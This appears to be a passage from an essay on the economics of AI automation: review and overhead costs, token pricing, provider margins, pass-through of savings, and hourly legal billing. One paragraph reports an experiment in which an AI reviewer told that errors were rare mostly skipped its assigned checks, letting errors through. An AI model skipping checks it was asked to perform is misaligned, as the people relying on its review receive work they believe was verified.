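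Good AI drafts sometimes save no time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians used AI drafts of reports on 24 patients. They rated the quality at 4.86 and the time saved at 4.79, on a scale where 5 was their usual standard, so they noticed no real gain. They were responsible for the content and still had to verify all of it, so reviewing took as long as before. In GDPval's terms, w was high but R was close to H. Three people's ratings are weak evidence, but the same would happen in any job where the reviewer must go back to every source.

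Correction can take up most of the human time on a task even when AI saves many hours. For *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors wrote a report on climate change with an AI assistant and logged about 46.5 hours across 104 versions. They spent 73% of that time in the phase that began with the AI's draft, when they doubled the length of the sections and raised the number of references from 26 to 79. But the total was only about 3.5 hours per author, which seems little for a scientific assessment, even allowing for offline work that the log missed. The right comparison for v is the number of hours the same job would take without AI.

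In some uses of AI, checking its output is nearly the whole cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI that flags possible errors in payments under SNAP, the US food aid programme, for staff to check. The simulation allows five minutes per flag, whether the flag is right or wrong. With AI flags alone, allowing ten minutes instead doubles the cost of the reviews. Even at five minutes per flag, staff would spend ten minutes for each real error if half the flags were false.

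The AI still saves money in the simulation. In the median jurisdiction, ordinary reviews of high-risk cases alone cost 2.8 times as much as using the flags together with ordinary reviews, assuming ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time.

### How much checking is worth paying for

GDPval's formula keeps the $86 review whatever the model's quality, but a sensible firm would check less as the model improved. Lijo works out how much less. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, finding it takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error costs someone ten hours later. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking costs more than the errors it would probably catch, which gives

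checking time = 5 × ln(q / 0.85%) minutes

Checking isn't worth the time when the error rate is below 0.85%, which is the 5 minutes divided by the 590 minutes that catching an error saves. At an error rate of 20% the reviewer should check for about 16 minutes, and at 10% for about 12. Each halving of the error rate cuts review time by 3.5 minutes, so it falls slowly as models improve.

For forecasts, this means v could stay fairly high for years for a particular kind of task, then drop quickly. The threshold depends on the stakes, and falls to about 0.08% if a missed error leads to 100 lost hours.

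A firm also has to know that its model is below the threshold. To be 95% confident of an error rate under 0.85%, it would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At GDPval's $86 per review, that would cost about $30,000. With the higher stakes, it would need about 3,600 error-free drafts, and reviewing them would cost more than $300,000. A firm that already reviews every draft collects this evidence anyway, but it may have to start again when the provider changes the model.

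After that, the firm could review only a sample. Reviewing 5% of the output at $86 each would cost an average of $4.30 per task, and v would drop from 0.24 to about 0.01 if the model rarely failed.

AI review might lower the floor sooner. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against companies' filings. When Lijo planted errors in 30% of the drafts and told the model so, no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, the model mostly skipped the checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference.

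In the same experiment, the model that wrote the drafts made no errors in 140 briefs when it worked without review. Adding a second model to check its work turned up nothing to correct and cost 2.2 times as much as giving the whole job to the better model.

The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly three times as many projects as people did, so AI reviewers can also be too lenient. They may work best where the answer can be looked up, as in the financial briefs.

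### Overhead charged by the hour

Overhead is the other cost that tends to stay when the AI takes over work, and ordinary accounting can hide this. Many firms spread overhead across jobs in proportion to labour hours. The invented firm does 1,000 jobs a year, each with ten hours of work and $100 of overhead, so its accountants would charge $10 of overhead to every hour.

In the example, the AI does five hours of human work per job and review adds 1.5 hours, so each job needs 3.5 fewer hours of labour. At the accountants' hourly rate, that seems to save $35 of overhead on top of the $140 of labour. Counting the overhead raises the estimated saving per job from $90 to $125, but the firm still pays the same $100,000 a year in rent, premiums and fees.

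The error can also grow over time. The same overhead is now spread over 6.5 hours per job instead of 10, so the overhead rate rises to about $15 an hour. If the firm uses that rate to judge its next AI project, each hour the project removes will seem to save more overhead than before. GDPval avoids this error because it values work at wages alone.

Different parts of overhead behave differently:

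- A lease costs the same until it ends, or until the firm finds a tenant for the empty space.
- Licences, filings and outside audits mostly depend on what the firm sells, so fewer staff hours don't make them cheaper.
- Premiums for insurance against faulty work depend on the risk and the amount of business. They could rise if the insurer is wary of AI. Premiums based on payroll do fall.
- Managers' pay counts as labour on the invoice, but a manager who had six people and now has four usually costs the same.

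The firm can avoid some of this overhead later. It can buy fewer per-employee software licenses at the next renewal, and if it loses enough staff, it can merge two teams under one manager. These savings come in steps. Suppose the firm rents two office units for $30,000 a year each, and the lease on one ends in two years. If the remaining staff fit into the other, the firm saves nothing for two years and then $30 per job. Over the five-year life of the AI system, that averages $18 per job, or 1.8% of the price.

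A forecaster should count savings on overhead only when the firm can end a specific contract or close a specific post, and only from the date it does so.

### Costs that come with the AI

The firm also takes on new work. Someone has to check that the system still works properly, keep records for customers or regulators, and deal with the consequences when a bad result gets through. These costs belong in k, the running cost.

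Some of these costs fall per job as volume grows, and others don't. If an employee at $40 an hour spends half a day a week monitoring the system, that costs about $8,000 a year, or $8 per job at 1,000 jobs a year. At a million jobs a year, it would be less than a cent per job if half a day were still enough. But if one job in 1,000 goes wrong after delivery and costs $10,000 to put right, that adds $10 per job at any scale. At 1,000 jobs a year, the two together would reduce the invented firm's saving from $90 to $72 per job. The firm should then subtract from the $10 what its staff's mistakes used to cost, which may well have been more than $10 per job.

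The people who do this work can be expensive. Bansch and Coyle (2026), writing for the consultancy Gartner in *The Hidden Workforce Costs of AI*, report that some AI specialists earn three to four times the average worker's pay, and that technical skills now stay current for as little as two to five years, down from eight to twelve. They also warn that output-based bonuses can rise when AI lets staff produce more, and predict that by 2029 firms will rehire for up to 30% of the roles AI displaces, often at higher pay.

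Bansch and Coyle claim that AI is moving workforce costs without reducing them. They don't support this with company accounts, and Gartner sells advice on the problem. Still, a forecast that counts the salaries a firm stops paying should also count the new ones. If the invented firm hired one specialist at $120 an hour for 500 hours a year, that would cost $60 per job, two thirds of its $90 saving. A vendor that serves many firms could spread the specialist's cost across them.

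## What the AI itself costs to run

The AI's running cost, k, is $20 on the $1,000 invoice, the smallest of the deductions. In GDPval it was 76 cents per task, compared with $86 for review. But agents that work for hours use far more computing than a single answer does, and by spring 2026 some companies' AI bills were well above budget.

### Four numbers for one job

Providers charge for models by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens and an agent uses 400,000 tokens in one attempt at a job. The provider charges $2 for that attempt but might spend only 60 cents on the computing. If 60% of attempts succeed, the computing bill per usable result is $2 ÷ 0.6, or $3.33. If checking each attempt takes six minutes at $40 an hour, it adds $4 per attempt, and the full cost of an accepted result is ($2 + $4) ÷ 0.6, or $10.

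"The cost of AI" could therefore mean the list price of $5 per million tokens, the $2 bill per attempt, the $10 cost per accepted result, or the provider's serving cost of 60 cents. A firm deciding whether to automate needs the $10 figure. In the saving identity, $3.33 of that $10 belongs in k and the rest in v.

A model with cheaper tokens can make a job more expensive. Suppose a rival model costs $1 per million tokens but needs 800,000 of them per attempt and succeeds only 30% of the time. Each attempt costs 80 cents in tokens plus $4 in other costs, so an accepted result costs ($0.80 + $4) ÷ 0.3, or $16. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, makes the same argument in the company's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026). She advises companies to add up everything they spend on a type of task, including employee time, review, retries and rework, and divide it by the number of results that met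 their standard.

One of Friar's examples is DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 72.7% of the tasks, compared with 69.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and its estimated computing charges were 36.2% lower. That makes Sol about 39% cheaper per completed task. OpenAI chose the comparison, and it leaves out the cost of reviewing the work, but it is more useful to a buyer than the models' list prices.

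### When the AI is cheaper than the worker

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a paper on how AI affects employment, build this comparison into a rule for when firms adopt AI. In their model, a person does a task in one hour for a wage w. The AI needs some computing and v hours of human review and correction to produce a result of the same quality. The firm uses the AI when

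p·q/γ + w·v ≤ w

Here p is the price of a unit of computing, q is the amount of computing the task needs, including retries, and γ (gamma) is the AI's efficiency, which reduces the computing needed. This formula uses q for what Esposito and Zhang call k, because k already stands for the running cost as a share of the price. Their v matches the v in the saving identity.

Solving for q gives the largest amount of computing worth buying for the task:

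q* = γ·(1 − v)·w / p

The invented firm's employment cost is $40 an hour and its v is 0.3, so review costs $12 and leaves $28 for computing. At $5 per million tokens and a γ of 1, the cutoff is 5.6 million tokens. A task that needs 4 million tokens costs $20 in computing and $12 in review, so the AI saves $8. A task that needs 7 million costs $47 in total, so the firm should leave it to a person.

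Halving the token price or doubling the AI's efficiency raises the cutoff to 11.2 million tokens. The cutoff depends just as much on review. With GPT-5's v of 0.85 after a single attempt in GDPval, only $6 is left for computing and the cutoff drops to 1.2 million tokens. If v reaches 1, the AI isn't worth using even when computing is free.

A firm that used the bare wage of $28 for w would wrongly conclude that the AI was slightly too expensive for the 4-million-token task, because it would count $20 for computing and $8.40 for review, or $28.40 in total.

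The rule assumes that the system is already in place, so any savings must still cover the cost of integrating it. In the model, the price of computing rises when many firms automate at once, which lowers the cutoff for all of them.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *Economic impact of AI*. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the research group Epoch AI published the estimate in September 2026, using five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. They found that the cost fell faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever did. At that rate, the invented firm's $20 would fall to $1.54 after a year.

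*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because newer models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. A firm whose job stays the same can benefit from the falling price by switching to the cheapest model that does the job well enough, but a firm that always buys the newest model may see its costs rise. Even a threefold rise would raise the AI cost from $20 to $60 and cut the saving on the invoice from 9% to 5%, unless the better model also reduced review.

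How fast the cost falls also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* cites an earlier estimate of the expected cost of one correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only about threefold a year on a harder set.

Firms also use more AI when it gets cheaper, which can raise their total bill under the adoption rule. Suppose a firm has 1,000 one-hour tasks whose computing needs are spread evenly from zero to 20 million tokens. The employment cost is still $40 and v is still 0.3, and the firm gives the AI every task below the cutoff.

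| Price per million tokens | Tasks given to the AI | Computing cost per AI task | Total computing bill | Saving after computing and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 280 | $14 | $3,920 | $3,920 |
| $2.50 | 560 | $14 | $7,840 | $7,840 |
| $1.40 | 1,000 | $14 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| $0.70 | 1,000 | $7 | $7,000 | $21,000 |

When the price halves from $5 to $2.50, the bill doubles. The tasks the AI already did become cheaper, but the firm adds 280 more, each needing at least twice as many tokens as the previous average. A finance department that expected the bill to fall with the price would have budgeted $1,960, a quarter of the actual bill. The firm would also save twice as much as before. The bill starts to fall only once the firm has no more tasks to hand over to the AI.

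Longer tasks have the same effect. Rita Sallam, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO Dive that the cost per token might seem to be dropping while the cost per completed task rises, because agents' work is becoming more complex. This is consistent with Epoch's figures, which are for a fixed level of performance, because companies keep giving agents harder work. KPMG's *How AI running costs are shaping business decisions* (2026) adds that providers increasingly charge by use instead of a fixed subscription, so a tool costs more to run as employees use it more.

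### Budgets that ran out

Uber is the most widely cited case of overspending. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report by The Information that engineers using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had used up Uber's AI budget for all of 2026. This took four months, according to Semafor's *Companies evaluate aggressive AI spending as costs pile up* (2026). In May, Uber's chief operating officer said AI costs were getting "harder to justify", according to Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), and in June the company capped employees' AI spending.

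An overspent budget shows that the forecast of use was too low, but not whether the extra use paid for itself, which depends on what the engineers produced. The executive's remark is better evidence that the extra use may not have paid for itself, though it is only an impression.

Landymore also quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, who told Axios in April that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Catanzaro runs applied deep learning research, and a team that develops AI models probably needs a lot of computing for experiments, whether or not it uses agents. His remark is therefore weak evidence of what an agent costs compared with the person it replaces, although the headline on Landymore's article presents it as bosses spending more on AI agents than on human workers.

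The corporate card company Ramp found that the heaviest corporate users of AI spend about $7,500 per employee per month on it, according to *AI is currently priced below cost. That won't last* (2026), a summary by IADS, an association of department stores. A US software engineer costs an employer about $16,000 a month, including overhead. If the engineer stays, the monthly cost rises to $23,500, so output has to rise by 47% to keep the cost of each piece of work the same. If the AI replaces the engineer, the employer doesn't immediately save the whole $16,000, because some of it is overhead.

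Employees who don't pay for their own tokens have little reason to follow the adoption rule. If staff in the 1,000-task example used the AI for every task at $5 per million tokens, the computing bill would be $50,000, but the labour saved after review would be only $28,000. Some employers encourage heavy use. Landymore reports that Meta bases performance reviews partly on how much AI employees use, and that some heavy users elsewhere run up token bills of more than $150,000 a month. A consultant told Axios that a client spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on employees' Claude licences. The client is anonymous and the account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence about typical spending.

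Surveys suggest that smaller overruns are common. In a survey of corporate leaders described in *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives* (2026), 42% called the cost of operating AI "largely invisible" and half had scaled back or paused AI projects. This appears to be the KPMG survey that Moore (2026) covered in *CEOs are being left baffled at the high cost*. In October, *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) covered two reports in which large consulting firms questioned whether organisations can sustain their AI spending. In November, *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most businesses were paying significantly more than they had expected.

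These surveys measure spending against a plan, and a firm could overspend because, like the firm in the table, it found more profitable uses than it had predicted. However, the 42% who can't see their running costs can't tell whether they overspent for this reason. The consulting firms behind such surveys also sell advice on controlling AI spending.

### Gartner's forecast for customer service

Gartner (2026) predicted in January that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 per customer problem resolved, more than many offshore human agents cost. The firm expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to shift from subsidising growth to seeking profits, and customer service work to become more complex, using more tokens and requiring expensive specialists. The $3 therefore covers more than computing, and some of it would fall under v or f in the saving identity.

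Whether $3 is expensive depends on whom the AI replaces. At the average US private employment cost of $46.89 an hour, $3 pays for just under four minutes of a person's time. AI at $3 would be cheaper than a US employee who needed ten minutes, even though it cost more than an offshore agent.

The savings from AI at $3 a contact also depend on how a company pays for human service. A company that pays an outside call centre per problem resolved saves the whole fee when it switches. A company with its own staff saves only the labour, which is about 70% of a service department's operating costs according to Swinscoe (2026), in *Is AI-Powered Service Going to Be More Expensive?*. For that company to break even, a contact handled by its staff must cost at least $4.29 in total.

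A second Gartner report, which Swinscoe covered in June, makes the stronger claim that as automation approaches 50%, the costs of licences, specialists and usage may exceed the savings from employing fewer frontline staff. In a department with a $10 million annual budget, labour would be about $7 million, so automating half of it would save at most $3.5 million a year. For Gartner's claim to hold, the new costs would have to exceed that amount, which is 35% of the old budget. That could happen in an offshore operation with low wages, but it seems unlikely where each customer contact is expensive.

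The main evidence against the $3 forecast is the falling price of computing. Suppose the computing for one resolution costs $1 in early 2026, and the price of the same performance falls only threefold a year, much more slowly than Epoch's estimate. Four years later, the same computing would cost about 1.2 cents. For computing alone to reach $3, each resolution would have to use about 240 times as much computing. For Gartner's forecast to hold, most of the increase would therefore have to come from specialists, licences and vendors' profit margins, or from AI handling much harder problems than it does now.

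In *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, Miller blames vendors for any such increase and calls it a failure of partnership, not technology. Miller works for Sabio, which sells customer service systems and so could benefit from this argument. In *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, published on the trade site CMSWire, Clark supports Gartner on one point, that a large company also pays for integration and controls, which don't get cheaper just because tokens do.

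Gartner also expects that by 2028, new rules guaranteeing customers access to a human will increase the number of contacts staff handle by 30%. In the saving identity, that would lower the automated share, a, and spread the cost of licences and specialists over fewer AI contacts. These effects could reduce savings more than a rise in token prices would.

### Is AI sold below cost?

Gartner's forecast relies partly on the common claim that providers sell AI at a loss and will have to raise prices. One of its analysts told Swinscoe that AI is "highly subsidized". IADS cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, and takes the $21 billion loss as a sign that today's prices can't last.

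The loss doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each query, because the $34 billion also pays for research, training new models, salaries, marketing and the computing for people who use ChatGPT for free. Training a model, like building a vision system, costs the same however much customers use it afterwards. A query loses money only if serving it costs more than its price.

Anthropic's reported losses are a poor measure of its computing costs. In a November 2026 update to its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, it reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, shows that $21.9 billion of this, or 94%, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes become a bigger liability when the company's value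 rises. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, instead attributes the loss largely to computing costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the same point as Sacra about the $80 billion loss for the first half of the year, when the company's cash flow was positive.

The prospectus allows a rough test of the subsidy claim. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Anthropic took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08 and made an operating profit of 8% of revenue. According to Sacra, the figure dropped to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing. This spending includes the computing used to train new models, so third-quarter customers paid at least 72% more than the cost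 of the computing used to serve them.

The ratio may be slightly too favorable to Anthropic. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that the company counts the full amount customers pay through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as revenue, and treats the partners' share as a sales cost. Those channels brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the partners kept a fifth of that, subtracting their share would lower the $1.72 to about $1.55, still well above a dollar.

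This is an average, and some customers, most likely heavy users on flat subscriptions, could still cost more than they pay. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by use (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*), so most business customers probably aren't getting subsidised computing.

Estimates of the margin on serving models vary widely. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44% for the second quarter. That now looks too low, because all of the company's computing, including training, used only 48% of its revenue, leaving 52%. The most recent figure is 85%, from the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the margin on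 serving customers, a query that brings in a dollar costs 15 cents to serve, and the price could fall more than sixfold before Anthropic lost money on it. Providers also find their own margins hard to predict. Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* reports that both companies fell short of their targets.

The subsidy argument is stronger when applied over several years, because prices then also have to cover training. Training never stops, since customers quickly move to newer models. According to Lorica, models less than about six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Even with training included, Anthropic was close to breaking even in the first nine months of 2026, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of about $33 billion. Prices about 4% higher would have covered all its costs if customers had bought just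 as much. Going by its 2025 accounts, OpenAI would have needed prices 2.6 times as high to break even.

Future spending could add to the pressure to raise prices. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic expects to spend about $448 billion on its commitments, mostly infrastructure, before the end of 2030. Its computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter was nearly $10 billion, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic could pay for the increase by selling more tokens or by charging more for each one, and it has already raised some prices. Lorica, however, expects prices to fall as models that anyone can download improve, because customers can switch to them instead of accepting a large price increase.

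### What a price change does to the saving

For the $1,000 invoice, the labour saved after review is $140 and the integration cost is $30. The table changes only the price of computing and assumes the whole $20 running cost is for computing.

| Change in the price of computing | Running cost per job | k | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 13-fold (one year of Epoch's trend) | $1.54 | 0.2% | 10.8% |
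| Stays the same | $20.00 | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Rises 4% (Anthropic covers all its operating costs) | $20.80 | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| Rises 2.6-fold (OpenAI covers its 2025 costs) | $52.31 | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Rises 5.5-fold | $110.00 | 11.0% | 0% |

Even free computing would add only two percentage points to the saving, because k is already small. Cheaper tokens will not transform a job like this one, since review costs three times as much as computing. A price rise can change the saving by more, but it would have to be more than fivefold to eliminate it.

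The heaviest users' bills could change much more. A 2.6-fold price rise would take Ramp's $7,500 a month to about $19,600, more than the $16,000 an engineer costs. A 13-fold fall would take it below $600.

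## Whether lower costs reach the customer's price

The 9% saving on the $1,000 invoice goes to the seller at first. Customers gain only if the seller charges less, and how much less depends on its competitors and how it bills. In economics, the pass-through is the fraction of a cost change that shows up in the customer's price. If the seller saves $90 and takes $60 off the invoice, the pass-through is two thirds.

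### Who gets the $90

After automation, the job costs the firm $840 instead of $930. Suppose a vendor charges for the system per job, so that the firm saves the full $90 on each extra job.

If several rivals can buy the same system, they undercut one another to win customers until the price falls to $910, which is the new cost plus the old $70 profit. The pass-through is then 100%. A firm that gets the system before its rivals can keep the $90 by still charging about $1,000 until they catch up.

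A dominant seller with no rival to undercut it still loses some customers whenever it raises its price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the seller's most profitable price is halfway between the cost of one more job and the price at which the last customer would leave. A $90 fall in that cost therefore lowers the price by $45. If a 1% price rise instead always loses about 3% of sales, the most profitable price is 1.5 times the cost of one more job, and the same fall in cost lowers the price by $135.

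Hourly billing can cut the customer's bill by far more than the firm saves. At the all-in rate of $100 an hour, reducing the job from ten hours to 6.5, including review, lowers the bill from $1,000 to $650. The customer saves $350 but the firm's costs fall by only $90, so the firm loses $190 on a job that used to earn it $70. It would have to charge $140 an hour to restore its $70 profit, or sell the freed hours to someone else.

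| How the firm charges | New price | Customer saves | Change in seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | $910 | $90 | $0 |
| Dominant seller, straight-line demand | $955 | $45 | +$45 |
| By the hour, rate stays at $100 | $650 | $350 | −$260 |
| By the hour, rate rises to about $154 | $1,000 | $0 | +$90 |

In every row, the customer's saving and the change in the seller's profit add up to $90. That is the real saving, the value of the labour the job no longer needs minus what the AI costs. Anything beyond it is a transfer between the customer and the seller. A forecaster who looked only at the customer's bill would report a saving of anywhere from $0 to $350 for the same system doing the same work.

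### What makes up a change in price

The reverse mistake is to see a price fall and conclude that AI has made production cheaper. An equation that Highfill and Samuels use in their study of AI and prices shows what else could be going on. For each industry,

growth in output price = sum over inputs of (input's share of revenue × growth in its price) − TFP growth

The inputs are labour, capital, and purchased energy, materials and services. The data come from the joint BEA and BLS production account, which, according to BEA, records outputs and inputs both in current prices and with price changes removed. If an industry's prices rise more slowly than its input prices can explain, the remainder counts as TFP growth, meaning better production.

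Suppose labour takes 32% of an industry's revenue, capital 19% and purchased inputs 49%. If pay rises by 4%, the price of capital by 2% and the price of purchased inputs by 3%, the output price would rise by 3.1% without productivity growth. With total factor productivity growth of 1%, it rises by 2.1%.

If the output price rises by only 1.1%, TFP may have grown by 2% instead of 1%, which could be an automation saving. But the same slower price rise would appear if pay had risen by 0.9% instead of 4%, if the price of purchased inputs had risen by 1% instead of 3%, or if the price of capital had fallen by about 3%. The accounts count profit as part of capital, so a fall in profit margins appears as a fall in the price of capital.

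Inferring costs from prices requires knowing what happened to pay, input prices and margins. Even growth in total factor productivity is only a clue, since it can also rise when a factory runs closer to full capacity or when statisticians change how they measure output.

Slower pay growth is hard to classify because AI may cause it. If AI does work that people used to do, employers need fewer people and can offer smaller raises. If customers pay less as a result, the amount they save is a transfer from staff.

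### Prices in the industries that use AI most

Highfill and Samuels used Census Bureau survey data on AI use to sort 61 private industries, then compared the 11 most AI-intensive with the other 50. They tested whether the gap between the two groups changed in 2022 and 2023, compared with 1997–2021, when they assume there was no significant use of AI. Their method uses the earlier years to predict how each industry would have developed and measures how far the AI-intensive ones departed from that prediction.

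Output prices in the AI-intensive industries grew 2.28 percentage points a year more slowly than the comparison predicts. Labour's share of revenue fell by 1.1 points a year relative to the other industries, while the shares of capital and materials rose. Labour's share fell for workers both with and without degrees. Highfill and Samuels find this fall only in the year-to-year changes, and AI use makes no measurable difference to the average level of the labour share.

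They also estimate how much each input's price contributed to the slower growth. The table adds the remainder, which the equation assigns to TFP.

| Source | Effect on yearly price growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Labour | −1.13 |
| Materials | −0.19 |
| Energy | 0.00 |
| Services | +0.18 |
| Capital | +0.98 |
| Remainder: faster TFP growth | −2.12 |
| Output price | −2.28 |

Labour and materials held prices down, but capital and services pushed them up by nearly as much. The effects of capital and services could easily be due to chance. If they are real, almost all of the slower price growth came from TFP, where an automation saving would appear. Capital's contribution also rose, whereas a squeeze on margins would have lowered it.

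The averages behind these results make AI seem a less likely cause. Price growth in the AI-intensive industries rose from 1.2% a year before 2022 to 2.3% in 2022 and 2023. The gap opened because price growth in the other industries rose much more, from 2.2% to 5.6%. Inflation was high in those years after the pandemic, and the method removes only the part that affected all industries equally. Oil prices, for example, jumped in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and oil extraction is probably among the other 50 industries. A jump like that would widen the gap even if AI had no effect. The period is also early for AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

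Highfill and Samuels say their results don't establish causation. They suggest that AI may be expensive in ways the accounts miss, and that firms may be temporarily underpaying workers to make up for it. The accounts don't show what each industry spends on AI, so the study can't compare that spending with the fall in labour's share. BEA's *AI's Relationship With Costs and Prices*, a summary of the study, repeats the call for data on this spending and for a way to track AI's price at constant quality.

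The result did hold up when AI intensity was defined by 2018 instead of 2022, which picks out early adopters. The slowdown in price growth was then 2.41 points.

### Lawyers who bill by the hour

Legal services nearly fit the third row of the table of prices above. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), standard hourly rates account for 90% of clients' legal spending. The report describes firms that spend millions on AI tools that cut ten hours of work to two, and then must either raise their rates enormously or lose revenue.

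The average rate for associates, the junior lawyers who do much of the research and drafting, is $798 an hour at the largest US firms, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026). If AI cuts a task from ten hours to two, the client's bill at that rate falls 80%, from $7,980 to $1,596. But the pay and benefits of lawyers and other staff who bill their time take up only 32% of the average firm's revenue. If that share applied here, the firm would save about $2,040, or 26% of the old bill, before paying for the AI. The other $4,300 or so of the client's savings would come out of revenue that had covered the firm's overhead and profit. To keep the same revenue from the task, the firm would have to charge $3,990 an hour, and Thomson Reuters doubts that clients would accept even $2,000 for an associate.

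So far, law firms have charged clients higher rates. The average firm's rates rose by 7.3% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and its profits rose by 13%. In the first quarter of 2026, rates at the 100 largest US firms grew by 9.8%, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026). Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reports another steep rise in the second quarter, with profit growing faster than revenue. Associates' rates are now 33% above their 2023 level.

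The price of a lawsuit or a contract depends on the hours billed as well as the hourly rate. If AI had cut the hours on the average matter by 20% in 2025, the average bill would have fallen by 14%, even with that year's 7.3% rise in rates. But the total hours that firms billed grew by 1.9%, so the number of matters would have had to grow by 27%. Trade wars and new regulations did create a lot of legal work, but probably not that much. More likely, AI had not yet cut billed hours by much.

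Some of the hours AI saves are hours that clients never paid for. Law firms collect only 85.6% of the value of associates' work and write off the rest. Thomson Reuters suggests that AI can cut these unpaid hours first. If an associate records ten hours and the client pays for about 8.6, a tool that removes the other 1.4 saves the firm time without changing the client's bill. Someone looking only at legal bills would then conclude that AI had saved nothing.

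Prices in the same market also fell without automation. Firms were raising their rates, but clients paid less per hour for the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024 because they moved work from the most expensive firms to cheaper ones. Lawyers at the 100 largest firms charged more than $1,000 an hour on average, and those elsewhere charged about $600. If a client buys 60 hours at $1,000 and 40 at $600, the average is $840. If both rates rise by 7.3% the next year and the client moves 15 hours to the cheaper firm, the average drops to $837.

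### Cheaper documents and expensive lawsuits

Clients might not pay less even if firms passed on every saving. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes what lawyers produce, such as briefs and contracts, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. AI may make the documents cheap but leave the result as expensive as before.

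AI may not lower clients' bills in legal disputes, mainly because each side needs better lawyers than its opponent. Suppose both sides pay for 100 hours of legal work and AI halves the time each document takes. If both then file twice as many documents, each still pays for 100 hours and neither is closer to winning. The extra work uses up the saving, so neither the law firms nor their clients gain.

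Curl and colleagues find a precedent in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but lawyers used the growing mass of digital files to create more work for their opponents. Among the 200 largest US companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is limited and that it is hard to say what digitisation caused. Merger agreements also grew longer, from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, though some of the added text may protect clients from new risks.

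Regulation limits how much of a cost saving reaches customers, because it keeps out competitors who might charge less. US states forbid nonlawyers from giving legal advice, and it is unclear how this applies to AI tools. Most states also restrict who may share in a law firm's fees, which makes it difficult to build a large, cheap provider. Arizona lifted its ownership restrictions, and the number of businesses licensed under the new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah had a similar scheme but tightened its requirements, and its number of licensed businesses fell from 39 to 11.

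The last obstacle is that judges and clients have limited time. If AI makes it cheaper to sue, courts will receive more cases, and judges will still have to decide them. A client who receives 50 well-drafted contract clauses still has to understand what they mean for the business.

The arms-race argument is weaker for legal work without an opponent, and Curl and colleagues exempt estate planning from it. They also see room for savings at small firms, where lawyers spend most of the day on tasks other than legal work. In a 2017 survey by Clio, a legal software company, lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6, at an average of $260 an hour, or $416 a day. If AI halved the other 5.7 hours and the lawyer filled the freed time with billable work, paid hours would rise to about 3.6 at the same collection rate. The lawyer could then earn the same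 $416 a day by charging $116 an hour. This would require more than twice as much paid work, but many people who can't afford a lawyer at $260 an hour might hire one at $116.

### Clients who want a share

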